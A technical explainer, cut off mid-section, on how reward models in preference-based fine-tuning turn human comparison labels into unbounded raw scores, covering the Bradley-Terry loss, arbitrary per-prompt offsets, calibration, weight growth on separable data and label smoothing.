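# Unbounded reward models in preference-based fine-tuning: scale, calibration and the meaning of raw scores

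## How preference labels become a reward score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, used as a proxy for how good people would find the response. Developers train it on preference labels, which are human judgements of which of two responses is better, and then use its scores to train a language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

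The method predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. For *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, asked which clip was better, and trained agents on a reward fitted to the answers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Preference training is now one stage of a longer process that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It is still used for tasks where a program can't check the answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a request for an engaging story in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

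### One comparison, from label to loss

Skywork, an AI developer that published a pair of reward models in 2024, demonstrates them on an arithmetic problem. Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 to Mark, buys 1 more, and splits what she has equally among herself and her 2 siblings. How many does each person get? Response A correctly arrives at 3. Response B correctly finds that there are 9 apples to share, but forgets to count Jane, divides by 2, gets 4.5 and answers 4. Skywork publishes no human verdict on this pair, but it is hard to imagine anyone picking B. If an annotator reads both responses and picks A, that choice is the preference label.

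The reward model begins as an ordinary language model. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the language model computes a list of numbers called its hidden state, and a final output layer converts this into a score for every possible next token. Developers replace that layer with a linear layer that has one output. The new layer multiplies each entry of the hidden state at the end of the response by a weight and adds up the products to get the raw score.

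*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built a reward model this way for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using a network of 6 billion parameters. The design has changed little since. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) has 72 billion parameters and still outputs a single number. The experiments in *OR Else* (2026) use a frozen 1-billion-parameter language model and train only an add-on network of about a million parameters.

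What connects the raw scores to the annotator's pick is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and takes the probability that a judge prefers A to B to be A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Lambert shows the step from there to reward models. Write each strength as e^r, so that r can be any real number, positive or negative, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength. The result is

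P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any real number into a probability between 0 and 1. Its inverse is the logit, or log-odds. The formula uses only the score gap, r_A − r_B, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability. A difference in raw scores predicts how often people choose one response over another, just as a difference in Elo points predicts how often one chess player beats another.

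Training then minimises a loss, which for one labelled pair is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The logarithm is the natural one. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average of this loss over the labelled pairs. The table gives the implied probability for a few score gaps, along with the loss when the annotator chose the higher-scored response and when they chose the lower-scored one.

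| Score gap | Implied probability of preferring the higher-scored response | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 5.007 |

As the gap between the two scores grows, each further increase of the same size adds less probability. The gradient on the weights shrinks too, because it is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice. Pairs with similar scores therefore drive most of the learning, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. On the apples problem, the larger of Skywork's two models gives response A a raw score of 0.5625 and response B −8.5. The formula converts this gap of about 9.06 into odds of roughly 8,600 to 1 in favour of A.

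*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, presents the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation that is useful because it gives a simple loss, so using it doesn't require believing that human preferences really follow a sigmoid. In the 2017 work on robots and Atari games, researchers added a correction that matters when the score gap is large. They assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, reasoning that people still make mistakes when one option is clearly better. This keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%. The standard loss for language models does not include this correction.

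### The kinds of label

The simplest label is a choice between two responses, and several other formats can be converted into such choices. Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to pick the best of four responses, because most of an annotator's effort goes into reading the prompt and a larger set gets more information from each reading. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

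Graded preference labels also record how much better one response is than the other. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference, a public set of about 40,000 comparisons, chose among "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in either direction. The dataset codes these choices as whole numbers from −3 to 3, excluding zero. Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest judgements, discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average.

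According to Lambert, the most common practice is to discard the grade and keep only which response was preferred. One alternative subtracts the grade from the score gap inside the loss, which trains the model to give wider gaps in clearer cases. Another multiplies the loss by the grade, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared these methods on the same data in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Multiplying raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test set of chosen and rejected responses, from 91.5% to 92.7%, and subtracting made no difference. The gain is modest and comes from one dataset of about 7,000 pairs.

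An absolute rating scores one response on its own, for instance from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. A model can learn such ratings without the Bradley-Terry formula, by minimising the squared error between its output and the rating. Ziegler and colleagues tried asking for absolute ratings early on and found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. The 2024 dataset shows what ratings can miss, because its annotators rated each response before comparing the two. Their ratings and comparisons mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.90), but they still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

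Finally, a label can record the share of annotators who preferred A, such as 0.7 if seven in ten did. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats this "soft" label as an estimate of the true preference probability. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes the usual practice as a majority vote, which records seven in ten as a plain win for A and discards the three dissenting votes. This choice affects the size of the scores. With a soft label of 0.7, the natural extension of the loss weights the two possible outcomes 0.7 and 0.3, and it is lowest at a score gap of about 0.85, where the sigmoid equals 0.7. With a plain win, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

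### How the score steers a language model

Best-of-n is the simplest use of the reward model. For each prompt, the language model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. With n = 16 on the apples problem, a language model that gets the sum right half the time would almost always produce at least one correct answer, and a good reward model would give it the highest score. This method leaves the language model's weights unchanged, but the model must write sixteen responses for every answer the system returns.

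Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead. The language model in training goes by the name of the policy. It writes responses, receives a reward for each, and shifts its probabilities towards the responses that earned more. Left alone, this process can drift into text unlike anything in the preference data, so developers keep a fixed copy of the starting model, the reference policy, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

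reward = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, r is the raw score, and π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to the response. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the term is called the KL penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made response A twenty times more probable than it was under the reference policy. The penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, which reduces the reward for A from 0.56 to 0.26. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) says the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

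The reward arrives only when the response is complete, so it doesn't show how much each token contributed. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, addresses this with a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the eventual reward from a partial response. PPO raises the probability of tokens that lead to more reward than the critic predicted and lowers it for tokens that lead to less. It also limits how far each update can move the policy. In both the summarisation work and InstructGPT, the critic started as a copy of the reward model.

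Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does not use a critic. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and −8.5, the mean is −3 and the standard deviation is about 3.4, so the best score becomes +1.04 and the worst becomes −1.64. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested a related method that compares the score of each of four responses with the average of the other three. With the same reward model, it reached 85.0 on Arena Hard, a chat benchmark judged by another language model, compared with 58.6 for PPO. They suspect that errors in the learned critic lowered PPO's result, though they did not isolate the cause.

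### Bounded labels, unbounded scores

Every label in this pipeline is bounded, but the raw score is not. A choice is A or B, a grade lies between −3 and 3, a rating between 0 and 4, and a share between 0 and 1. Skywork's smaller model learned from the same collection of about 80,000 pairs as the larger one. It scores the correct apples answer 13.6875 and the wrong one −9.1875. That gap of 22.875 implies odds of about 8.6 billion to 1, while the larger model's gap implied 8,600 to 1. Distinguishing these two predictions empirically would take more annotators than anyone could feasibly recruit.

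The reward becomes unbounded when fine-tuning begins. During reward model training, a sigmoid converts the gap between two responses' scores into a probability, which is compared with the preference label. For fine-tuning, developers drop the sigmoid and give the optimiser the raw score. "Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020), for example, uses the reward model's logit as the reward.

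"Unbounded" can then mean four different things, and a reward model may have some of these properties without the others.

- The output layer has no built-in limit. It computes a weighted sum, and nothing after the sum squashes the result into a range.
- The training loss has no finite optimum. Given a plain choice between two responses, a wider gap in the right direction always lowers the loss a little further. A model that learns absolute ratings has the same unrestricted output layer, but its loss is lowest when the score equals the rating.
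- A policy can keep finding higher scores. As it changes, it writes responses unlike any that annotators compared, and the optimiser favours whichever of them score best. Ziegler and colleagues guarded against this in some runs by collecting new labels and retraining the reward model as the policy moved.
- The distribution of scores has a heavy tail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition: the share of responses scoring above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. A normal distribution has no maximum either, but its tail is light and extreme values are vanishingly rare. The two open reward models that they tested looked mostly light-tailed.

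A reward model is called unbounded when its developers set no ceiling on its scores in advance. The scores are still finite. Kwa and colleagues point out that a model which reads text of limited length has only finitely many possible inputs. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, for example, allows about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens, and once the reward model's weights are fixed, one of them has the highest score. But no one can search that many responses to find that score, and retraining the reward model would change it.

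## Why the score has no fixed zero

A raw score has no fixed zero either, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only score gaps. A developer could even add a different amount for each prompt without changing any prediction, since annotators compare responses to the same prompt. Let C(x) be any function of the prompt x alone, and define a second reward model by r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). For any two responses A and B,

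r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + C(x)] − [r(x, B) + C(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The offset C(x) cancels, so both reward models give every pair the same preference probability and have the same loss on any set of labels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the Bradley-Terry model "underdetermined" for this reason. Adding more labels of the same kind doesn't determine C(x). *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for its chat models, but these don't constrain C(x) because each was between two responses to the same prompt.

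Suppose one person asks for a recipe and another asks for a poem, and two reward models score two responses to each request.

| Response | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 3 | −5 |
| Recipe B | 1 | −7 |
| Poem A | 2 | 2 |
| Poem B | 1 | 1 |

Model N gives the same scores as Model M for the poem request and scores 8 points lower for the recipe request. Both predict that 88% of people prefer recipe A to recipe B and that 73% prefer poem A to poem B, so they fit the labels equally well. But Model M ranks recipe A above poem A, while Model N ranks it below both poems, and the labels provide no way to tell which ranking is right. A negative score also doesn't mean that a response is bad, since Model N gives −5 to a recipe that most people would choose over recipe B. A pass mark of 0 would accept all four responses under Model M and only the poems under Model N.

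The sigmoid of a single score isn't the probability that the response is good. For Recipe A, it is 95% under Model M and 0.7% under Model N. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) warn that any non-linear function of the raw score depends on the arbitrary C(x), so they subtract a reference response's score before applying one.

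The offset doesn't affect best-of-n, because it shifts the scores of all n candidates for a prompt equally and the winner stays the same. It can matter again when several reward models are combined. A cautious developer might score each response by the lowest score that any of the models gives it. If one model's offset is far below the others', its scores will always be the lowest, and they alone will determine every ranking. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that medians are just as meaningless when the offsets differ. An average is safe for ranking responses to one prompt, since the differing offsets average to a single amount that is added to every response's score.

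### Pass marks in practice

The algebra allows an unrelated offset for each prompt, but a reward model computes every score with the same weights, so its offsets may well be similar across similar prompts. Developers can also check a threshold against responses that people have labelled individually.

Meta did something like this in 2023. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and used the sigmoid to put their scores on a scale from 0 to 1. During reinforcement learning, the policy normally received the helpfulness score. It received the safety score instead if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe responses, or if the safety score was below 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below this threshold were unsafe (precision), and 55% of the unsafe responses scored below it (recall).

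A sigmoid output of 0.15 corresponds to a raw score of about −1.73, which is a fixed threshold for every prompt. The precision figure is good evidence that this threshold was useful on the prompts tested. But computing precision requires knowing which individual responses are unsafe, and comparisons don't include that information. The figure also applies only to the reward model that Meta tested. Meta trained new reward models as it collected more comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the offset. If retraining lowered every score by 1, a response at −1.5 (0.18 after the sigmoid) would fall to −2.5 (0.08) and drop below the threshold, even though every preference prediction would stay the same.

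*Llama 2* also argues more broadly that the reward works "as a point-wise metric", meaning that a single score is informative. Three annotators rated responses on a seven-point scale, and Meta found the average reward scores well calibrated against the ratings. The offsets are therefore unlikely to have dominated the scores. This result is weaker support for a threshold, because a threshold applies to one response at a time, and offsets on individual prompts can cancel out in an average. For applications such as safety filtering, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends adding a calibration layer that converts scores into probabilities.

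Meta also used the safety score in a way that needs no fixed zero. To produce safer training examples, it added a safety instruction to a prompt, generated a new answer, and kept that answer only if it scored higher than the original.

### Pulling the scores towards zero

Developers can remove the ambiguity cheaply by changing the loss. Eisenstein and colleagues add the term

η · [r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected)]²,

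with η set to 0.01, which pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero. Model M's recipe scores sum to 4, so the term adds 0.16 to the loss. Model N's sum to −12, which adds 1.44. Scores of +1 and −1 add nothing and keep the gap of 2, so training now favours them over both alternatives. With a common zero, the median or minimum of several reward models makes sense again.

The term can slightly distort the gaps between scores when a prompt has more than two responses. If annotators compare A with B, B with C, and A with C, the three pairwise sums can all be zero only if all three scores are zero, which would erase the gaps. This distortion is a reason to keep η small.

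The centring term puts zero at the midpoint of whatever pairs the annotators saw, so it can't provide a standard of quality. If both recipes are poisonous, the less poisonous one still gets +1, and if both are excellent, the slightly worse one gets −1. Centring may even make a fixed pass mark less useful, because it trains the network to discard differences in overall quality between prompts.

Researchers disagree about whether the term has other benefits. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports that it helped a reward model separate good mathematical solutions from bad ones. *BaseReward* (2025), which concerns reward models for images and text, tests coefficients from 0 to 0.1 and omits the term from its default recipe. Neither result shows that a score of zero is meaningful.

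### Labels that contain a zero

Comparing responses to different prompts would tie the prompts' offsets together, since the score gap between a recipe and a poem includes the difference between their prompts' offsets. If enough such comparisons linked all the prompts, only one free constant would remain for the whole reward model. Scores could then be ranked across prompts, though zero would still be arbitrary. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows these comparisons, and favours them because the responses tend to differ more in quality, which makes the labels more reliable. But people may not be able to judge consistently whether a recipe answers its request better than a poem answers a different one.

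Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let the annotator reject every response and fix the score of that option at 0. The score of a response is then the log-odds that an annotator would choose it over rejecting everything, so a positive score means "acceptable for this prompt" and a score of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Some existing datasets could have supported this. For example, annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could mark both responses as invalid, but the developers excluded those pairs during cleaning.

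When zero represents the option to reject every response, resampling the training data can shift it. Suppose annotators reject everything 10% of the time and choose each of two responses 45% of the time. A developer who resamples the data so that all three outcomes are equally common lowers every learned score by log(0.45/0.10), or about 1.5. Responses that most annotators would have accepted can then fall below zero and look unacceptable.

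Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human annotators. A small language model continued each review, and a continuation counted as acceptable if the classifier judged it positive. Best-of-n raised the average quality of the selected response. But the selected response scored above zero and was actually unacceptable on 104 of 1,000 prompts with one sample, and on 210 with 32, because more samples give the reward model more chances to overrate a bad response. Rho and Lee therefore raised the pass mark with the number of samples, up to about 0.75 at 32. When they checked the best response after 16 samples and again after 32, the failures fell from 210 to 63, and average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The simulated annotators' choices had exactly the kind of noise that the reward model assumes, so real annotators would be a harder test.

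### What the labels do fix

Under the Bradley-Terry assumptions, the labels fix the size of the gap between two scores but not the zero. One way to derive the formula assumes that an annotator's impression of each response is its score plus random noise, and that the annotator picks the response with the higher impression. If the noise follows a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability of preferring A is exactly σ(r_A − r_B). The standard distribution's scale of one sets the unit for the scores, so a gap of 2 means log-odds of 2, or odds of 7.4 to 1. If the noise were twice as wide, the same labels would give gaps twice as large.

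The Bradley-Terry model assumes fixed noise, so the score gap between two responses has to reflect both their difference in quality and how much annotators disagree. Annotators might split evenly over a pair of jokes because both are mediocre, or because half of them love the first joke and the other half love the second. The model gives a gap of zero in both cases. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, note that the model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap.

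A Gaussian reward model tries to separate quality from disagreement by giving each response two numbers. The mean r is its average appeal, and the standard deviation s measures how much opinions of it vary. The probability of preferring A becomes

P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Adding a constant to both means still changes nothing. Now multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number changes nothing either. Means of 3 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 give a probability of 92%, and so do means of 30 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. The model has gained a way to describe disagreement and lost the unit that made a gap of 2 interpretable.

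### Two bars for each response

Fang and colleagues restore both the zero and the scale with two yes-or-no labels for each response: does it clear a low bar, and does it clear a high bar? Call the bars τ₁ and τ₂, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of clearing them. Convert each probability into a z-score, z = Φ⁻¹(q), which is the number of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds the bar. This gives two equations with two unknowns:

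r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂.

Subtracting one from the other removes r, and the solution is

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

We can put the bars at −1 and 1. If 84% of people think a joke clears the low bar and 50% think it clears the high bar, the z-scores are 1 and 0, so s = 2 and r = 1. If 98% think another joke clears the low bar and 50% think it clears the high bar, the z-scores are about 2 and 0, so s = 1 and r = 1. The two jokes have the same average appeal, r, but the first has a larger s because it divides opinion more. A single bar would give only one equation, which isn't enough to find both r and s. The numbers −1 and 1 are arbitrary, so the meaning of the scale comes entirely from how the annotators understand the two bars.

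In a simulation with known means and standard deviations, the two-bar model recovered both, while models trained only on preferences did not. On real data, Fang and colleagues had no human answers to the two questions, so they used labels from a Skywork reward model and two DeepSeek language models. The DeepSeek models graded each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, such as factual correctness and clarity. The table gives the accuracy of 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on about 20,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, and of the label sources on their own. PPE-P, like RewardBench, tests whether a reward model picks the preferred response.

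| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Gaussian | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Two bars, labels from Skywork | 82.7% | 63.0% |
| Two bars, labels from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.9% | 61.4% |
| Two bars, labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.8% | 61.4% |
| Skywork alone | 93.1% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 86.1% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 81.7% | 57.6% |

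The gains on PPE-P are small, and they don't appear on every dataset. Trained on MultiPref, another set of human comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model scored 59.3% on PPE-P and the two-bar model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels scored 58.2%. Fang and colleagues also report better results when the two-bar models are used for best-of-n or PPO, as scored by a separate, larger reward model.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from recovering the zero and the scale, because the two-bar models learned from the judgements of other AI models, unlike the Bradley-Terry and Gaussian models in the comparison. Skywork's reward model is far more accurate than any of the models trained with its labels, so some of the gain could come from the knowledge in those labels. That can't explain all of it, because the models trained with DeepSeek-V4-Flash labels on HelpSteer3 beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash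 itself on both tests.

The bars in these experiments are not absolute standards either. Fang and colleagues set them at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores in the training data, so a response clears the low bar by outscoring the bottom quarter of that dataset, however good or bad the dataset is. The Skywork labels have a further weakness because they come from comparing one reward model's raw scores across different prompts, so they are affected by any offsets that model learned.

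## Why the scores have no ceiling, and how their range compares with the labels

For a single pair of responses, the Bradley-Terry loss has a best-fitting score gap that depends only on how often annotators agree. Suppose a share p of annotators prefer A to B, and write d for the score gap r_A − r_B. The average loss over those annotators is

L(d) = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d).

The slope of this function is σ(d) − p. The loss falls while σ(d) is below p and rises once σ(d) is above p, so it is lowest where the two are equal. Solving σ(d) = p gives

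d = log[p / (1 − p)],

which is the logit of the agreement rate. The best gap is 0.85 at 70% agreement, 2.2 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. At 100% the formula divides by zero, so there is no best gap. The labels themselves are bounded, since p can't exceed 1, but the logit stretches the last percentage point of agreement over every gap from 4.6 to infinity.

A small panel of annotators can't show where a pair falls within that stretch. With five annotators, the best-fitting gap is 0.41 for a 3–2 split, 1.39 for a 4–1 split, and infinity for a 5–0 vote. With one annotator, every pair looks unanimous. If 70% of people would prefer A, the gap that matches the population is 0.85, but the best fit to a single label has a 70% chance of being plus infinity and a 30% chance of being minus infinity.

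Most pairs carry only one label by the time training starts. Even developers who collect several judgements usually merge them first. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with a version of Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.489 for the raw judgements. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers applied the filter described earlier for HelpSteer3-Preference, which removed the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement, and dropped the 22% whose average rounded to zero. With this cleaning, the reward model's RewardBench accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 92.7% when they kept the widely disputed pairs and 92.3% when they also used every judgement instead of the closest three. But the cleaning also removed much of the disagreement that would have kept score gaps small.

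A reward model can still learn agreement rates from single labels if it treats similar pairs alike. Suppose ten pairs each set a terse answer against a chatty one, and annotators choose the terse answer in seven. A network that can't distinguish the pairs must give them all the same gap, and a gap of 0.85 fits the labels best. But if the network can distinguish them, it can memorise each label, pushing seven gaps towards plus infinity and three towards minus infinity.

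### When every training pair is in the right order

Suppose a reward model has ordered three training pairs correctly, with score gaps of 0.5, 1 and 2. The average loss is 0.305. Doubling every score doubles every gap and lowers the loss to 0.153. Multiplying the original scores by ten lowers it to about 0.002. The ranking of the responses stays the same. This works for any number of correctly ordered pairs, because multiplying the scores by a factor above one widens every gap, and a wider gap has a lower loss. A network can easily make this change by scaling up the weights of its final layer.

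A single mistake is enough to stop this. If we add a fourth pair that the model gets wrong by 1 point, the loss on that pair rises almost in proportion as the scores grow, while further reductions in loss on the other three shrink towards zero. The total loss is now lowest when the original scores are multiplied by about 0.96, so they were already close to the best size.

In 1957, long before reward models existed, Lester Ford gave the condition for a finite Bradley-Terry solution when every item has its own freely adjustable score. However the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. Yan (2014) expresses this condition as a graph in which an arrow runs from the winner to the loser of each comparison, and there must be a route along the arrows from every item to every other. If A has beaten B and B has beaten C, no route leads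 back from C, and its score can fall without limit. One win for C over A would create that route and make all three scores finite. For records that fail the condition, Yan proposes changing the wins and losses slightly so that a finite solution exists.

Preference datasets usually fall far short of the condition for finite scores. Each response typically appears in only one comparison, so the loser has no wins. If each response had its own free score, fitting such a dataset would push the gap between the two scores in every pair to infinity.

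A reward model computes its scores from shared weights, so the condition becomes whether the data are linearly separable. For each pair, let x be the hidden state at the end of the chosen response minus the one at the end of the rejected response. The score gap is then w · x, where w is the list of weights in the final layer. The data are linearly separable if some w makes this gap positive for every pair. This is easy when the hidden state has more entries than there are training pairs. If no pair's x is a linear combination of the others, some w gives every pair a gap of exactly 1, whatever the labels are. Llama 3.1 70B, the network behind the HelpSteer2-Preference reward models, has hidden states with 8,192 entries, and its training set had 6,766 pairs. Its final layer alone could probably order all of them correctly, even if the labels were random.

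Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the weights grow in this situation. They first prove that training has no finite stopping point. From any finite weights, a step in the direction of a separating solution widens every gap and lowers the loss, so the slope can't be zero. They then show that after t steps of gradient descent the weights are approximately

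w(t) ≈ ŵ · log t,

where ŵ is the shortest list of weights that gives every training pair a gap of at least 1.

The growth is logarithmic because a pair loses influence as its gap grows. For a large gap d, the pair's push on the weights is about e^(−d). A gap that grows at the rate e^(−d) follows d = log t, so ten times as many steps add only about 2.3 points to the narrowest gaps. The other gaps grow in proportion. If ŵ gives an easy pair a gap of 8, the same tenfold increase adds about 18 points to it. The easy pairs' gaps widen fastest, even though those pairs now have almost no influence on the weights, because the hard pairs keep the shared weights growing.

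Accuracy figures don't show this growth. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, and continued training long after it had fitted the training images.

| Passes over the data | Size of weights (norm) | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
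| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The weights doubled in size and the network made fewer mistakes on new images, but its validation loss more than doubled because its confidence in the remaining wrong answers kept rising. Soudry and colleagues conclude that developers should use the error rate to decide when to stop training and ignore a rising validation loss. This advice is sensible for a reward model that only picks the best of n responses, but less safe when the raw score becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, because the size of each mistake then matters as well as the number.

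The theorem covers linear predictors and plain gradient descent, and extends to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer. Developers usually train reward models with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser. In an example from Soudry and colleagues, Adam also separated the training data, but the weights settled in a different direction than under gradient descent. The logarithmic rate is therefore a rough guide for real reward models. The loss itself has no finite optimum, whichever optimiser is used. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes late training on separable data as mostly growth in the size of the weights, with a slow change in their direction.

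### What keeps the scores finite in practice

The gaps between scores are limited mainly because training is short. Wang and colleagues trained their Bradley-Terry models for one pass over the data, which is about 53 updates at 128 pairs per update. With more than one pass, validation loss rose drastically and RewardBench accuracy fell. This is probably because every pair is new on the first pass, so the network can lower the loss only by learning what pairs have in common, and disagreement between similar pairs limits the score gaps. On a second pass, the network can start to memorise individual pairs.

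Even 53 updates can widen the range of scores considerably. The best reward model from this work gave the responses in RewardBench raw scores from −33.50 to 2.654. A response that scored about −15 was as likely to be the rejected one as the chosen one. The human grades behind these scores run from −3 to 3. The network had begun as a model of helpfulness ratings, with outputs mostly between 0 and 4, and its output layer had the same form before and after Bradley-Terry training, so the change of loss caused much of the widening. After training, the researchers moved the weights further in the direction that training had taken them, by a factor of 1.52, because this improved accuracy. This step probably widened the range too.

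Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, can give the loss a finite optimum. As a gap grows, the gradient that widens it shrinks exponentially while the penalty's gradient grows, so the two eventually balance. Take one pair whose gap equals a single weight w, and add the penalty (λ/2) · w² to the loss. The gap settles at about 3.4 with λ = 0.01 and about 5.2 with λ = 0.001. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* used this kind of penalty in its work on robots and Atari games, and tuned its strength to keep the loss on held-out comparisons 10% to 50% above the training loss. It also rescaled the finished rewards to a constant standard deviation, which removed any remaining growth before they reached the agent.

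Weight decay has little effect in a short fine-tuning run. At a learning rate of two millionths and a decay coefficient of 0.1, AdamW would shrink the weights by about one part in 100,000 over 53 updates. The small number of updates limits the scores far more than weight decay does.

Ties and contradictory labels limit the gap between scores more directly. In the robot and Atari experiments, people could mark two clips as equally good, and the loss treated this as half a vote for each. The loss for such a pair is lowest when the two scores are equal, even if the model memorises the label. Wang and colleagues made the HelpSteer2-Preference annotators choose a side, to discourage them from staying neutral and make them look for small differences. This gives more information about which response each annotator prefers, but two nearly identical responses can then produce the same binary label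 as a correct answer and a wrong one.

### Smoothed labels and random answers

Label smoothing artificially adds some disagreement to the labels. The developer replaces each "A is better" label with "95% A, 5% B" before computing the loss. The best gap for a unanimous pair is then log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. If the gap grows beyond that, to 9 for example, the slope of the loss reverses and training narrows the gap.

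This caps the ideal gap for a labelled pair, but the reward model can still score some pairs further apart. Suppose annotators agree that A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. With 5% smoothing, the ideal gap for each pair is 2.94, but all three pairs can't have that gap because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The best compromise puts neighbours about 2.3 apart and A about 4.6 above C.

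*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* corrects for random answers in a way that looks similar but behaves quite differently. It assumes a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, so the predicted probability of preferring A becomes 0.05 + 0.9 · σ(d). This probability keeps rising toward 95% as the gap widens but never reaches it, so a unanimous pair still has no best-fitting finite gap.

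Smoothing applies the formula 0.05 + 0.9p to the label, whereas the random-answer assumption applies the same formula to the prediction. They therefore shift the best gap in opposite directions:

| Annotators who prefer A | Standard loss | Labels smoothed by 5% | 10% random answers assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.82 | 2.83 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.25 | no finite gap |
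| 99% | 4.60 | 2.77 | no finite gap |
| 100% | no finite gap | 2.94 | no finite gap |

If people do answer at random 10% of the time, the last column recovers the preferences of attentive annotators, and they would produce 95% agreement when they were unanimous. The correction also protects the model from mislabelled pairs, because the loss on any one label can't exceed −log 0.05, or about 3. But this protection weakens the limit on score growth described above. Under the standard loss, the gradient from a pair that the model ranks against its label increases as the scores grow. Under the random-answer assumption that gradient falls towards zero, so one wrong label no longer limits the scale of the other scores.

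### What graded labels do to the gap

Unlike a binary label, a grade such as "much better" seems to indicate how wide the gap between two responses' scores should be. Three common ways of using grades differ in whether they set an upper limit on that gap.

The margin loss subtracts a number m from the gap:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

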